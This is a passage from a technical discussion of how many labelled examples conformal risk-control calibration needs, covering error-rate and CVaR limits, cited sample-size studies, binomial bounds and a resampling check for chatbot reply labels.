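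*IntroConformal* (2026) varies the number of labels from 50 to 400 in a test on false statements in image descriptions, and recommends about 200. Of the two models it discusses in detail, one had almost no errors at any size, while the other needed a larger set before its risk stabilised. The guaranteed limit in this test was 17%, so the first model's steady results mostly reflect a loose limit and are little guide to how many labels a tighter one would need.

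For CVaR, *Performative Risk Control* (2025) gives one useful sample size but doesn't show how results change as the sample grows. It limits the CVaR at level 0.9 in credit scoring, where the loss is zero for most people. It raised the sample to 10,000 because those zeros don't help to choose the cut-off. Even at that size, it describes its bounds as somewhat generous.

### A plateau at 10% doesn't carry over to 1%

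*ConformalGuard* (2026) keeps a filter from blocking more than 1% of legitimate actions on average. With 100 labelled examples, the average share blocked stayed below 1%, but the share varied a lot between calibration sets. The share of bad actions caught stabilised from 500 labels onward, and *ConformalGuard* recommends using at least 1,000.

A simple calculation explains the variation. With 100 labels and a 1% target, the cut-off is the highest score among the legitimate examples. The filter then has a 13% chance of blocking more than 2% of legitimate actions in the long run. That chance falls to about 3% with 500 labels and 0.5% with 1,000.

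The number of failures also matters more here than the number of labels. With an error rate of 10%, 200 labels contain about 20 errors, but with a rate of 1%, it takes about 2,000 labels to find that many. So if results stop changing at 200 labels for an average error of 10%, the corresponding number is about 2,000 for a limit of 0.10 on the CVaR at level 0.9, because for yes/no losses that limit means a failure rate of at most 1%.

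Bates and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb from simulations, that a calibration set is large enough once the upper bound is within 10% of the true risk. By that standard, they needed about 1,000 labels for a target risk of 10%, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%.

These counts are too low for yes/no labels, presumably because the simulated losses varied much less than yes/no losses do. With δ = 0.05, the exact binomial bound comes within 10% of the observed rate only after about 300 failures. That takes roughly 2,800 labels at a failure rate of 10%, 30,000 at 1% and 300,000 at 0.1%. Few developers need such precision, but anyone who relies on the rule should check what kind of loss it was derived from.

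### A resampling check on one's own labels

A team can draw this kind of curve from labels it already has. Suppose it has 800 labelled replies. It first fixes the chatbot, the scoring program, the candidate cut-offs, the bound and δ. It then draws several hundred random subsets of 100, 200 and 400 labels and runs the whole calibration procedure on each, including any correction for trying several cut-offs. Prompts from the same conversation should either all be included in a subset or all be left out.

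For each subset, the team records whether any cut-off passed and which one the procedure selected. It can measure the accepted share on a large set of unlabelled replies, which removes one source of noise. It needs the labels left out of the subset only to estimate the risk.

Averages alone can mislead. If the accepted share jumps from zero to about 60%, as in Basu's tests, an average of 30% doesn't describe any actual calibration set. The team should look at the share of subsets that certify nothing and the accepted share among the worst tenth of subsets. If the true failure rate is 3% and the limit is 5%, the exact binomial bound for a single cut-off passes with about 19% of independent sets of 100 labels, 28% of sets of 200, 58% of sets of 400 and 87% of sets of 800. The pass rate is therefore still rising substantially after 400 labels.

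Subsets should contain at most half of the labels, because larger ones overlap too much. Even at half, the overlap makes the measured spread of the cut-off too small. If the spread is 0.030 across subsets of 400 drawn from 800 labels, it would be about 0.030/√0.5, or 0.042, across fresh sets of 400. Across fresh sets of 800, it would be about 0.030, if the spread keeps shrinking as 1/√n.

Like the bootstrap, the check can't reveal failures that are missing from the pool. If none of the 800 replies is severe, the CVaR curve will look reassuringly flat. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies is missing from 45% of pools this size.

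The team can also invalidate its guarantee by reporting the best subset from the check, or by collecting more labels after a disappointing curve and recalculating an ordinary bound on all of them. It can safely run the check on pilot labels, choose a sample size, and then calibrate on fresh labels. Another option is a betting bound, which allows repeated checks.
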